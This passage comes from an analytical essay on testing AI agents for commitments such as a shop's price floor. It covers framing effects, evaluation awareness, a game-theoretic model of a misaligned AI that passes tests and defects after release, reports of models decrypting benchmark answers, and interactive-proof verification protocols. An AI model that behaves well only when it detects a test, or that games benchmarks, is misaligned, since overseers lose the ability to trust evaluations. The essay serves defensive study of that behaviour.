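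| Offers accepted, out of 100 | Plain wording | Loss wording | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 or more | 60 | 69 | 62 |
| Below $40 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The average violation rate for offers below $40 is 1%, but a buyer who always uses the loss wording faces a rate of 9%. Language models often show this kind of gap on ordinary tasks too. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), one version of a small Llama model scored 0.58 on average across a set of prompt templates and 0.47 on the worst. The worst of ten wordings can look bad partly by chance, so the tester should rerun the loss wording on new offers before quoting the 9%.

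### How much wording changes what models do

The largest reported shifts come from changing the story around a game. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lorè and Heydari in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 played four games under several descriptions. They compared a business meeting between chief executives with a conversation between friends, using 300 runs per model for each combination of game and story. They estimated cooperation rates from published charts, so the figures are approximate. The table shows the rates for two of the games.

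| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, business | Prisoner's Dilemma, friends | Stag Hunt, business | Stag Hunt, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 32.3% | 16.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 98.7% | 81.7% | 99.7% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3.3% | 91.3% | 56.7% | 100% |

In the Stag Hunt, cooperating yields the highest payoff only if the other player also cooperates, so a player who expects more cooperation from a friend has a good reason to change its move. That reason is missing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does. GPT-4's complete reversal there can be reasonable only if the model assumed the friendship was worth something beyond the stated payoffs, and a buyer could exploit such an assumption with a friendly tone.

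Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also propose a robustness score for a pair of descriptions:

*R* = 1 − *D*/ln 2

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The score is 1 if the model chooses its moves with the same probabilities under both descriptions, and 0 if the two sets of choices don't overlap. With more than two descriptions, the score uses the pair that produces the largest difference, so averaging can't hide a single bad wording. GPT-4's score in the Prisoner's Dilemma is about 0.05. Across all models and games, the friendly story raised cooperation by about 44 percentage points, or 31 after the researchers shrank every effect by 30% as a precaution. These models are old, but *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) covers 82 models from 11 families in a voting game and also finds that decisions change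 between logically equivalent descriptions, by amounts that vary widely across families.

An experiment on market manipulation is closer to the case where a counterparty tries to talk an agent into something it should refuse. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) had Gemma 3 12B play a silver trader at Deutsche Bank in a simulation built from the records of a real court case. A trader at UBS repeatedly asked it to help move the price. Margolin ran each version of the UBS messages for ten episodes, with six scored requests in each. The table shows how often the agent traded in the direction UBS wanted. The added sentences are from the first request.

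| Version | Sentence added to "Can you help me push silver down?" | Went along |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 5% |
| Gain | "If it drops, we both come out ahead." | 10% (may be chance) |
| Credit | The gain, plus praise for the agent's influence | 18% |
| Loss | "If it stays up here, we're both underwater." | 25% |
| Blame | The loss, plus responsibility for changing it | 33% |

These versions aren't strictly equivalent, because the added sentences give the agent information about both sides' positions. But helping a competitor manipulate a price is wrong whether or not it prevents a loss, just as selling below $40 breaks the shop's commitment whatever the buyer's reason. The measure is imperfect because the agent may sometimes have traded in that direction for other reasons. Margolin's significance tests treated each episode as one unit, because an agent's six responses within an episode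 influence one another. A tester who reworded whole conversations with the lamp agent would likewise have to treat each conversation as one unit.

Rewording an offer often changes a decision without reversing it. In the main study by Zhang and colleagues, which covered seven models and 240 scenarios, switching between gain and loss wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases, but only 0.63% went from yes to no or back. Nearly all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". A selling agent that wavers like this might reply with a question or a counteroffer instead of a refusal. Neither breaks the commitment, but a buyer can use either reply to push further in the next message.

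An agent's choice can change when the same options are listed in a different order. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, each with the structure of a simple game. In 180 of them, two players who can't communicate both do well only if they choose the same option. The models managed this 85% of the time with the options in their original order, but their success rate fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the options. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it fell by only three to six points. Choosing the first option is a sensible way to match a partner who sees the same list. In a sale, the order shouldn't matter, but an agent with this habit might favour whichever deal the buyer mentions first.

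The same study shows that wording can be hard to separate from information. When numerical payoffs were added to scenarios that had described the outcomes in words, the share of socially best choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game fell by an average of 10.6 points. The numbers rank the outcomes as the story does, but they also show how much better one outcome is than another and make the scenario look more like a textbook exercise. Either difference could explain a change in behaviour.

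Changing the language of a negotiation can also change how often models accept offers. *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,320 games between pairs drawn from four models, played in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. The rules stayed in English, and one added line told the players which language to bargain in. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players accepted 93.1% of proposals in English, 88.3% in Hindi, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati, though the difference between Hindi and English could be due to chance. Acceptance remained lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English when the researchers reworded the added line or wrote it in the target language.

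But the language changed the proposals as well as the responses. Opening offers averaged 38.0 units in Punjabi and 43.3 in English, so some of the extra refusals may have been reasonable reactions to worse offers. The Gujarati offers averaged almost the same as the English ones but varied more, which could also have led to more refusals. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by translating fixed offers instead of letting another model bargain freely. In a buyer-seller game, which is closer to the lamp shop, the language made no significant difference to how the two divided the gains.

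de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, applied several reframings to the same tasks. They gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems in eight versions, including an unchanged control, a paraphrase, a different order of facts, a longer and a shorter text, and a business setting. They counted a result as stable if the solution's similarity to a reference answer changed by less than 0.05. Stability ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B. The researchers conclude that larger models are less stable, but by this measure the larger model was the more stable one in two of the three families with two sizes. Each model answered each version only once, so these rates mix the effect of wording with ordinary randomness. A correct answer in different words could also count as unstable.

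### An experiment in which the appeal made no difference

Some changes in wording have little effect. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), 15 agents played 1,049 games in which one agent asked for donations and the other held $100 and was told to prioritize keeping it. In half the games the requester spoke for one identifiable person, and in the other half for a group in a crisis. The messages clearly differed, with requesters naming a person in 80% of them in the first condition and 44% in the second. But the holders gave away 19.8% of the money in the first and 22.0% in the second, a difference that could be chance.

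A small experiment can miss a real difference between two wordings, so Sadab and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of a chosen size. They ruled out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly $6.50, but not one of 0.15. They also checked whether opposite effects on different requesters had cancelled out, and found no more variation than chance would produce. A shop needs tests like these to claim that its agent ignores wording, and the tests must rule out any difference large enough to matter for a $40 lamp.

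The identity of the holder explained 47% of the variation in the amounts given, and the identity of the requester only 2%. This suggests that choosing or training a better agent protects a shop more than worrying about which buyer it will face. But these were typical requesters, who wrote their messages without first testing them on a copy of the holder, so we can infer little from the result about the best message a buyer could find with access to the disclosed policy.

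### Consistent violations and untested wordings

An agent that sells for $35 under all ten wordings is consistent, but it breaks its commitment every time. In the reanalysis by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had the best robustness score partly because it rarely cooperated under either description. The tester therefore has to compare each decision with the floor as well as with the other decisions. Metamorphic testing on its own is most useful for commitments that have no such simple rule, such as a promise to treat customers alike whatever their name or language.

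A buyer can also combine reframings. If each of the seven kinds in the table has ten variants and a message can leave out any kind, one offer has 11⁷, or about 19.5 million, versions. At one cent per run, testing them all would cost about $195,000 per offer. Covering every pair of variants of different kinds could take as few as 121 messages, but could miss a weakness that appears only when three variants are combined, such as when a buyer writes in Gujarati, uses the loss wording and splits the offer into three messages. Each kind also has far more than ten possible variants.

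A buyer can try more than ten wordings. Suppose one rewording in 1,000 gets a lamp for $35. Ten random wordings have a 1% chance of including such a rewording, while a buyer who spends $30 to try 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding one. The result from the worst wording tested is therefore only a lower limit on what a buyer can achieve, and the tester should start a search from that wording rather than treat the result as final.

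Besides rewording an offer, the buyer can lie. A message claiming that the manager has already approved $30 isn't equivalent to a plain offer of $30, so a test limited to equivalent wordings would leave it out. Converting every offer to a standard form before it reaches the policy could remove both the false claim and differences in wording. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, always stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure cut the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level expected from ordinary randomness.

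## What can tests show if the policy can tell a test from a real deal?

A buyer has to search for a message that makes the lamp agent sell below $40, but the shop's owner chooses the agent and can pick one that keeps the commitment in tests and breaks it in real deals. Volkswagen did the same with diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. The cars were clean during the tests, so repeating the tests would only have produced more good results.

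*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes similar cases. HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them months after a software update, as HP had planned. In another case, nobody intended to cheat. Researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to avoid fast replicators, so they measured replication in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly everywhere except in those episodes. A shop that trains many agents and keeps the one that passes the café's tests and sells the most lamps could get a similar result by accident.

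### A game between the tester and the policy

Kovařík and colleagues argue that testing must account for systems that respond strategically to being tested. In their example, an AI coding assistant either complies on each task by writing secure code or defects by writing vulnerable code. A company runs it on 1,000 test tasks and releases it for 10,000 real ones only if it finds no defections. The company initially believes there is a 50% chance that the AI is misaligned. In the simplest version, an aligned AI always complies, while a misaligned AI gets a payoff of 1 for each defection after release and 0 for everything else.

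If a misaligned AI defected on 1% of tasks regardless of the circumstances, it would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing. A strategic AI that recognises every test would comply in all of them and defect after release. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, it has to choose one probability of defecting, *p*, for both. Its expected payoff is then

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000 × *p*

This is highest at *p* = 1/1,001, where the AI has a 37% chance of passing and defects about ten times if it passes. Tests that look exactly like real tasks therefore catch most misaligned AIs and limit how often the rest defect.

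Tests can miss defection if the AI can recognise even a few real tasks. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain a sign that testers can't imitate and that no test contains. A misaligned AI that defects only when it sees the sign will pass every test and still defect about 100 times in 10,000 real tasks. With 1,000 tests, this is its best strategy as long as at least one real task in 1,001 contains the sign.

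| Behaviour of a misaligned AI | Chance of passing | Average defections after release | Chance that an AI that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on 1% of all tasks | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |
| Can't tell tests from real tasks | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Recognises 1% of real tasks | 100% | 100 | 50% |

Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the third case that enough tests can make the harm as small as one likes. An AI may also have a way to do harm that testers don't recognise, such as selling a lamp for $45 with a $10 voucher. The policy doesn't have to reason about any of this, because the owner can do that when choosing the policy.

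### How well current models recognise tests

Language models are good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 50%. This doesn't show that the models would think about the question without being asked.

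Many tests are also easy to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested it relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

Reading a model's replies for remarks about being tested will miss most of its awareness of tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activations of six open-weight models differed between test questions and real chats. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it suspected a test. Anthropic similarly reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being tested but doesn't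 always say so. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

### What models do when they recognise a test

In some experiments, awareness of being tested makes models behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from one environment.

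Researchers can also change a model's awareness of being tested directly, by altering its activations. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, covert harmful behaviour becomes more common when this awareness is removed and less common when it is added. Anthropic found a smaller effect in Claude Opus 4.6, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or it may spot misuse partly by asking itself whether a request is a test, which it would also do in real use.

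Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a substantial one, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a similar Google DeepMind finding that Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle to solve. The lamp agent might likewise accept $35 if it treats the offer as a test of helpfulness, but refuse if it treats the offer as a test of the price floor.

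A tester therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse. Anthropic's figures don't show how large the correction should be either. Anthropic linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

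### Does testing get harder as agents become more capable?

One argument is that tests predict behaviour less well as agents become more capable, because more capable agents take more features of their situation into account and a test must reproduce every feature that the behaviour depends on. Part of this argument fits the evidence. In all three families of closed models that Li and colleagues tested, the newest model was best at recognising tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

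But an agent can notice a feature without letting it affect a decision, as when it reliably refuses every price below $40 whatever it notices. In the budget negotiations described earlier, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning kept to its budget with every kind of seller, while the less capable Llama-3.3-70B broke its limit far more often with some sellers than with others. The stronger model was therefore easier to predict on this commitment. An agent's better perception makes testing harder if its owner or training has given it a reason to use what it notices.

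More capable models can also help testers build realistic tests. Kovařík and colleagues leave open whether progress will be faster in building such tests or in detecting them.

### What a copy of the policy gives the tester

A policy that accepts with probability *a*(*x*) in situation *x* does so whether *x* comes from a tester or a customer, so it can behave differently in tests only if the situations differ. A tester with a full copy controls everything the policy observes, including the date and any customer records it looks up. The tester can also reset the copy after every run so that it can't count earlier tests. The practical difficulty is producing situations that look real.

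Replaying real records solves much of this problem. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with earlier GPT-5 models up to a user's message, then had a newer model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replays as tests, about the same share as it did of real conversations. For GPT-5.4, the misbehaviour rates forecast from replays were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

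The largest error involved cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, mainly because the replay system didn't fully match the real one. Agents that use tools are especially hard to replay, since a tool's answer may depend on the state of the outside world. In a separate experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools. A second model, shown a real run and a simulated one, initially mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, or about chance, once the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only services. A tester of the lamp agent would need similar stand-ins for the shop's stock list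 and payment system.

Replays also have limits that better simulation won't remove. Like other random tests, they will probably miss very rare failures and messages that a buyer deliberately crafts. The café needs the shop's records, and a dishonest owner could leave out the revealing ones. Public data are a weaker substitute. When Williams and colleagues replayed public chats instead of recent private ones, the average error of their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

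Testers should also keep their inputs secret, because an owner who knows them can train the agent to pass. Even without such training, a model may recognise a published test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. The café should therefore get the final policy file before it chooses its tests, and run them on its own computers. If it tests the agent through the shop's web page, the owner can read the messages and may be able to tell which visitors are testers. Even with these precautions, there are hidden triggers that no efficient test can detect.

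### When the owner gains from passing honestly

An owner who earns money from honest deals has more to lose by failing a test. In the game, suppose a misaligned AI gets a payoff of *u* for complying after release, compared with 1 for defecting. If it can't tell tests from real tasks, it does best never to defect when

*u* ≥ 1/(*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, honest work only has to be worth about a thousandth as much as cheating. If a shop earns $10 from a customer by keeping its commitment and $12 by breaking it, one test would be enough. This assumes that the test looks real, that the tester recognises any violation, and that a shop that fails loses all the business.

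The tester also has to run the test and act on the result. In the earlier example, Bobble sometimes cheated because Alice was tempted to skip the $7,000 check. If Alice commits to checking, for example by paying an auditor in advance, Bobble does best to supply an honest AI every time. Alice then earns $25,000 − $7,000 = $18,000, compared with $16,250 before, and Bobble still earns $25,000. Without checks, Bobble would need a way to commit to giving up the extra $125,000 it could get by stealing. Testing makes cooperation possible with a much weaker commitment, since Alice only has to resist saving $7,000.

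Checks before the deal don't remove the temptation to cheat afterwards. Singh proved in October 2026 that no test can by itself limit behaviour that starts only after an irrevocable certificate has been issued. The café therefore needs some way to check real deals and to withdraw its approval.

Suppose the café inspects the payment records of a random 1% of the shop's sales, and the shop makes an extra $5 on each secret sale below $40. A penalty of more than $500 for every such sale found makes cheating unprofitable on average. The agent can't recognise which deals will be checked, because the café picks them afterwards. This works only if the shop can't hide sales from the records and the café can collect the penalty, perhaps from a deposit. The café could also send people to make low offers and actually buy the lamp if the agent accepts, so these offers would be both tests and real deals.

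Repeated dealings add a penalty for cheating that needs no contract. If the café orders 20 lamps a year and the shop earns $10 on each, a shop caught cheating loses $200 a year in future profit. The penalty deters cheating only if the café is likely to find out, and it deters less when the shop is about to close or the café is about to place its last order. In those cases, the café should inspect more sales or ask for a larger deposit.

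## Can an untrusted prover help a tester check more?

The shop knows far more about its agent than the café does. It has the training records, more computing power and thousands of logged conversations, and it could hand over its own test results. The café can't trust those results, because the shop may profit from hiding violations. An interactive proof is a procedure for using a better-informed party's help without trusting it.

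### How an interactive proof works

The party that makes a claim and tries to show that it is true is called the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. Suppose a shopkeeper tells a colour-blind customer that one of two lamps is red and the other green. The lamps look identical to the customer, who can still check the claim:

1. The customer shows the shopkeeper one lamp in each hand.
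2. The customer takes both lamps behind a curtain and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them.
3. The customer comes back and asks the shopkeeper whether the lamps have changed places.
4. They repeat this 20 times, and the customer believes the claim only if the shopkeeper is right every time.

If the colours differ, an honest shopkeeper always answers correctly. If they don't, the shopkeeper can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses is less than one in a million. The coin tosses must stay secret, because a shopkeeper who saw them would pass with two identical lamps.

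*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the two conditions that such a procedure must meet. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability called the soundness error. In the lamp example, the soundness error is one in 2²⁰.

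Amit and colleagues cite Adi Shamir's theorem that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. One such problem is whether a network with published weights refuses every low offer of up to fifty words, because a computer could try the messages one by one and reuse the same memory. So the shop's claim has an interactive proof in principle. But with every known general method, the honest prover would have to do about as much work as trying all 10²⁰⁰ messages. Research on verifying models has therefore concentrated on claims that a prover can support with a feasible number of runs, and most of these are claims about averages.

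### Comparing a model with the best of its kind

Suppose the shop pays a company to train a model that predicts which customers will pay $45 for a lamp. The company could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training program. But *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a proof wouldn't reveal skewed training data, or a training run that went as planned and still produced a poor model. The paper proposes checking the trained model instead, and calls this PAC verification. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard term in learning theory for a model that is very likely to be nearly as accurate as possible.

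The prover proposes a model, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. With high probability, any model the verifier accepts must satisfy

error rate of the model ≤ lowest error rate in an agreed class of models + *ε*

The prover and the verifier can both draw random examples with the correct answers. The procedure is worthwhile if the verifier needs many fewer examples than it would take to train a model from scratch.

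When the best model in the class makes almost no errors, the verifier only has to check that the proposed model's error rate is below about *ε*. The number of examples this takes doesn't depend on how complicated the class is. The price floor is such a case, because an agent can refuse every low offer. The café can therefore compare the violation rate with zero and doesn't need a prover.

Showing that a proposed model is close to the best in its class is much harder if the model is wrong about 15% of customers. Customers may be so unpredictable that 15% is excellent, or another model in the class may be wrong about only 2%. A small sample can confirm the 15% but doesn't show what the best alternative would achieve. The prover has to show that no other model in the class does much better, including models that nobody has trained.

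For some classes, the prover can do this with a short piece of evidence. One such class contains the rules "a customer will pay $45 if they order at least *t* lamps", one for each *t*. Suppose 15% of customers order fewer than five lamps and pay, while 15% order ten or more and refuse. A rule that is right about anyone in the first group must predict that everyone who orders ten or more lamps will pay, so it is wrong about the whole second group. Every rule is therefore wrong about at least 15% of customers. The prover names the two groups, and the verifier needs only a modest sample to confirm their sizes. Goldwasser and colleagues call this evidence a certificate of loss.

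The method extends to models that contain *d* such rules, for example one for each type of customer. Learning all *d* rules takes a number of examples proportional to *d*, but the verifier needs only about √*d* because it can check all the certificates together. For 10,000 types of customer, that is on the order of 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee is weaker here, since the accepted model may have up to twice the lowest error rate, plus *ε*.

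A prover can also help when it has better access than the verifier. In a case described by Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover can look up the right answer for any input it chooses, while the verifier sees only random examples. The verifier runs a learning algorithm and passes the algorithm's questions to the prover, designing them so that it already knows the answers to a random subset from its own examples. The prover can't tell which ones, so every lie risks detection. This works for functions built from a small number of parity patterns, a broad class that includes decision trees and that researchers widely assume is hard to learn from random examples alone. A café that lets the shop run tests on its behalf could use the same method by mixing in messages that it has already run itself.

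But verification doesn't always take far fewer examples than learning. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which the verifier needs as many random examples as a learner does, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever access the prover has.

Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, show that the saving is at most quadratic. At a fixed accuracy, the verifier always needs at least on the order of √*d* random examples, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class of models, the largest number of inputs that those models can label in every possible way.

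To see why, take *d* inputs that the class can label in any way, and suppose the verifier must distinguish two cases. Either each label is a fresh coin toss and every model is wrong half the time, or a model in the class produced the labels and is never wrong. The examples look the same in both cases until an input repeats, because only a repeated input can appear with two different labels. Repeats become likely after about √*d* draws, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the verifier therefore needs on the order of 1,000 examples even with a prover's help.

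Mutreja and Shafer also give a protocol that needs only about √*d* examples for one class of models, without the factor of two in the error rate. They extend the definition so that a client can compare a model with what a particular training algorithm would produce, instead of with the best model in a class. This suits practical training methods, which often aren't guaranteed to find a nearly optimal model.

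### Checking a rate that the owner has measured

Most claims about an agent don't mention other agents. Suppose the shop claims that its agent answers 90% of complaints politely. A person has to judge each reply, which costs $1. The café wants to accept the claim if it is true and reject it if the real figure is off by more than one percentage point, so the gap *g* between what it must accept and what it must reject is 0.01. Without help, the café would need to judge on the order of 1/*g*² = 10,000 replies.

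Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how a prover can take over most of this work. Ignoring constants, their simplest protocol works like this:

1. The café draws 10,000 complaints at random and sends them to the shop.
2. The shop runs the agent on all of them, judges the replies and returns 10,000 verdicts.
3. The café checks that the verdicts average about 90%.
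4. The café picks 100 of the complaints at random, runs the agent on them, judges the replies itself and rejects the claim if any of the shop's verdicts is wrong.

The agent has to give both sides the same reply to the same complaint, for example because they use the same random seed.

The shop has to falsify about 100 of the 10,000 verdicts to hide a shortfall of one percentage point. Each of the café's checks then has a 1% chance of hitting a false verdict, so the café has a 63% chance of finding at least one with 100 checks and a 95% chance with 300. The café pays $100 to $300 for judging instead of $10,000, and the shop pays the rest. Couteau and colleagues consider this reasonable because the owner benefits from a favourable result. They prove that no protocol can reduce these numbers by more than a constant factor. But the constants are large, and the paper's formula for the sample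 size gives about 200,000 complaints for *g* = 0.01, even if each side accepts an error probability of one in three.

The prover can reduce how many draws the café has to judge, but not how many it has to collect. If the true rate were 88%, a dishonest shop could give the same answers an honest shop would give at 90%. Only the café's own sample could reveal the difference, and distinguishing two rates this close takes on the order of 1/*g*² draws. Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of conversation with the prover changes this, as long as the rates aren't close to 0% or 100%.

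If the shop claims a rate of zero, the café needs neither the large sample nor the prover. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a violation are enough for *g* = 0.01, and the café already runs at least that many spot checks in the protocol. The shop's help is therefore least useful for the price floor, where the café wants the claimed rate to be zero.

The protocol is more useful for comparisons, such as a promise to accept $45 equally often from customers who write in Gujarati and in English. For each language, the café can check how often customers write in it and how often they write in it and get the lamp, then divide the second rate by the first to get the acceptance rate. But if only one customer in 100 writes in Gujarati, the café has to know the rates for that group 100 times more precisely. By the protocol's formulas, the café needs 100 times as many checks and the shop 10,000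 times as many evaluations, unless they can draw messages in Gujarati directly.

The café and the shop may also disagree honestly about whether a reply is polite. Couteau and colleagues have a version of the protocol that tolerates a limited number of these mismatches. For yes-or-no verdicts, it works only if *g* is more than twice the share of replies they disagree on. If they disagree on 0.3% of replies, the usable gap shrinks from 1% to 0.4%. The shop then has to judge about 62,500 replies instead of 10,000, and the café 625 instead of 100. If they disagree on 5%, the café can't detect errors smaller than ten percentage points, however many replies it checks.

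### Test sets that anyone can reproduce

The café can avoid collecting complaints if a public program generates them from random numbers. Both sides can then reproduce any message in the test set, and the café has to generate only the 100 or so that it checks. To stop the shop from preparing for the test, they can agree to take the random numbers from the first national lottery draw after the shop has fixed the agent and the rules for judging it.

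The shop can then run the agent on the test set once, and any number of customers can each check a small part of the results. At 95% confidence, testing 100 commitments with the same messages requires a test set only about twice as large as the one needed for a single commitment. Each customer still has to keep their choice of spot checks secret until the shop has submitted its verdicts. Otherwise the shop could falsify only the verdicts that nobody will check.

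The result applies to the generated messages, which may differ from those of real customers. Let *τ* be the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A rate measured on generated messages can then be wrong by up to *τ* for real ones. With *τ* = 1%, a violation rate of 0.1% in the test set allows a rate of 1.1% among customers. Rates within small groups are even less reliable. If a group makes up a share *β* of the generated messages, Couteau and colleagues show that a rate within the group can be off by up to

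2*τ*/(*β* − *τ*)

For *τ* = 1% and *β* = 5%, this is 50 percentage points. The protocol doesn't measure *τ*, so the café needs separate evidence about it.

For a buyer who always sends the same carefully chosen message, *τ* is close to 100%, so the proof gives no information about that buyer's chance of success. PAC verification has the same limit, because it measures errors under the distribution from which both sides draw their examples. Couteau and colleagues acknowledge this limit for tests with altered inputs, where a prover can certify how often a model's answer changes on average under a chosen distribution of alterations, but not that the answer stays the same under every permitted alteration.

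### Two provers who contradict each other

With a single prover, the café has to look for false verdicts at random. It could do better if someone who knew the right answers pointed to a false one. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies a verifier with two competing provers, at least one of whom is honest, although the verifier doesn't know which. The café's two provers could be the lamp shop and a rival that would like to embarrass the lamp shop.

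Suppose only 16 low offers can reach the agent, and it accepts four of them: numbers 3, 6, 7 and 13. The owner claims it accepts only three. In each round, the owner has to split its latest count between two halves of the list, and the rival points to a half where the count is wrong.

| Offers in dispute | Owner's claim for each half | True number in each half | Half the rival points to |
|---|---|---|---|
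| 1–16 | 2 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 1–8 |
| 1–8 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 5–8 |
| 5–8 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 7–8 |
| 7–8 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 7 |

The owner has now claimed that the agent refuses offer 7. The café runs the agent on that offer, sees it accept, and knows that the owner's count was false. The owner can't avoid this, because a false total must be false for at least one of its halves. The café then repeats the procedure with the roles reversed, so that a dishonest rival can't exaggerate the count either. Together, the two procedures take two runs of the agent. Doubling the list adds one round but no runs, so 10²⁰⁰ possible messages would take 665 rounds and two runs.

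This works only if there is a definite rule for whether each message counts as a violation. If the agent answers at random, the café can count the messages that the agent has more than a 1% chance of accepting. To complete the last step, the café must calculate that chance from the network or estimate it with repeated runs.

The same method lets a verifier draw random samples from a set whose members are too rare to find by chance. Suppose the shop updates its agent, and the old and new versions decide differently on only one message in a billion. Random tests would almost never include such a message. The café can have the provers count these messages. It then picks a random number up to that total, such as 3,127, and asks for the 3,127th of these messages in alphabetical order. It uses the halving procedure to confirm that exactly 3,126 of them come before the one it receives. After drawing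 enough messages this way, the café works out the right decision for each and chooses the version that was right more often.

Canetti and colleagues prove that the chosen model's error rate is then very likely to be at most 1 + *ε* times that of the better model. The number of messages the café must judge depends on *ε*, not on how rarely the models disagree. To get a comparable guarantee with only one prover, a verifier would have to know the right answer for almost every possible input. The café can leave most of the judging to the provers. The first time they give different verdicts on a message, the café judges that message itself and from then on believes the prover who was right.

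These error rates also depend on a distribution of messages, and the café has to know each message's probability under it. Canetti and colleagues show that if a verifier can only draw random samples, the number of samples it needs grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks to zero.

### A claim that no violation exists

The count of violations doesn't depend on a distribution over messages. If the procedure establishes that none of the 10²⁰⁰ messages is in the violation set, the café has a guarantee for all of them, including any that a buyer might choose. No other protocol described so far offers the café as strong a guarantee.

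The difficulty is that the theorem requires an honest prover to know the right count, and therefore which messages lead to violations. Canetti and colleagues show that provers who can only run a model may need to try a constant share of all possible inputs. Letting the prover read the whole model doesn't solve this in general, because a protocol that made the prover efficient could also solve logic problems that computer scientists believe take exponential time. Provers can work efficiently in special cases, such as when a model's decision depends on only a few known features of its input. With 20 yes-or-no features, the prover would have about a million cases to count, but a language model that reads free text is not that simple.

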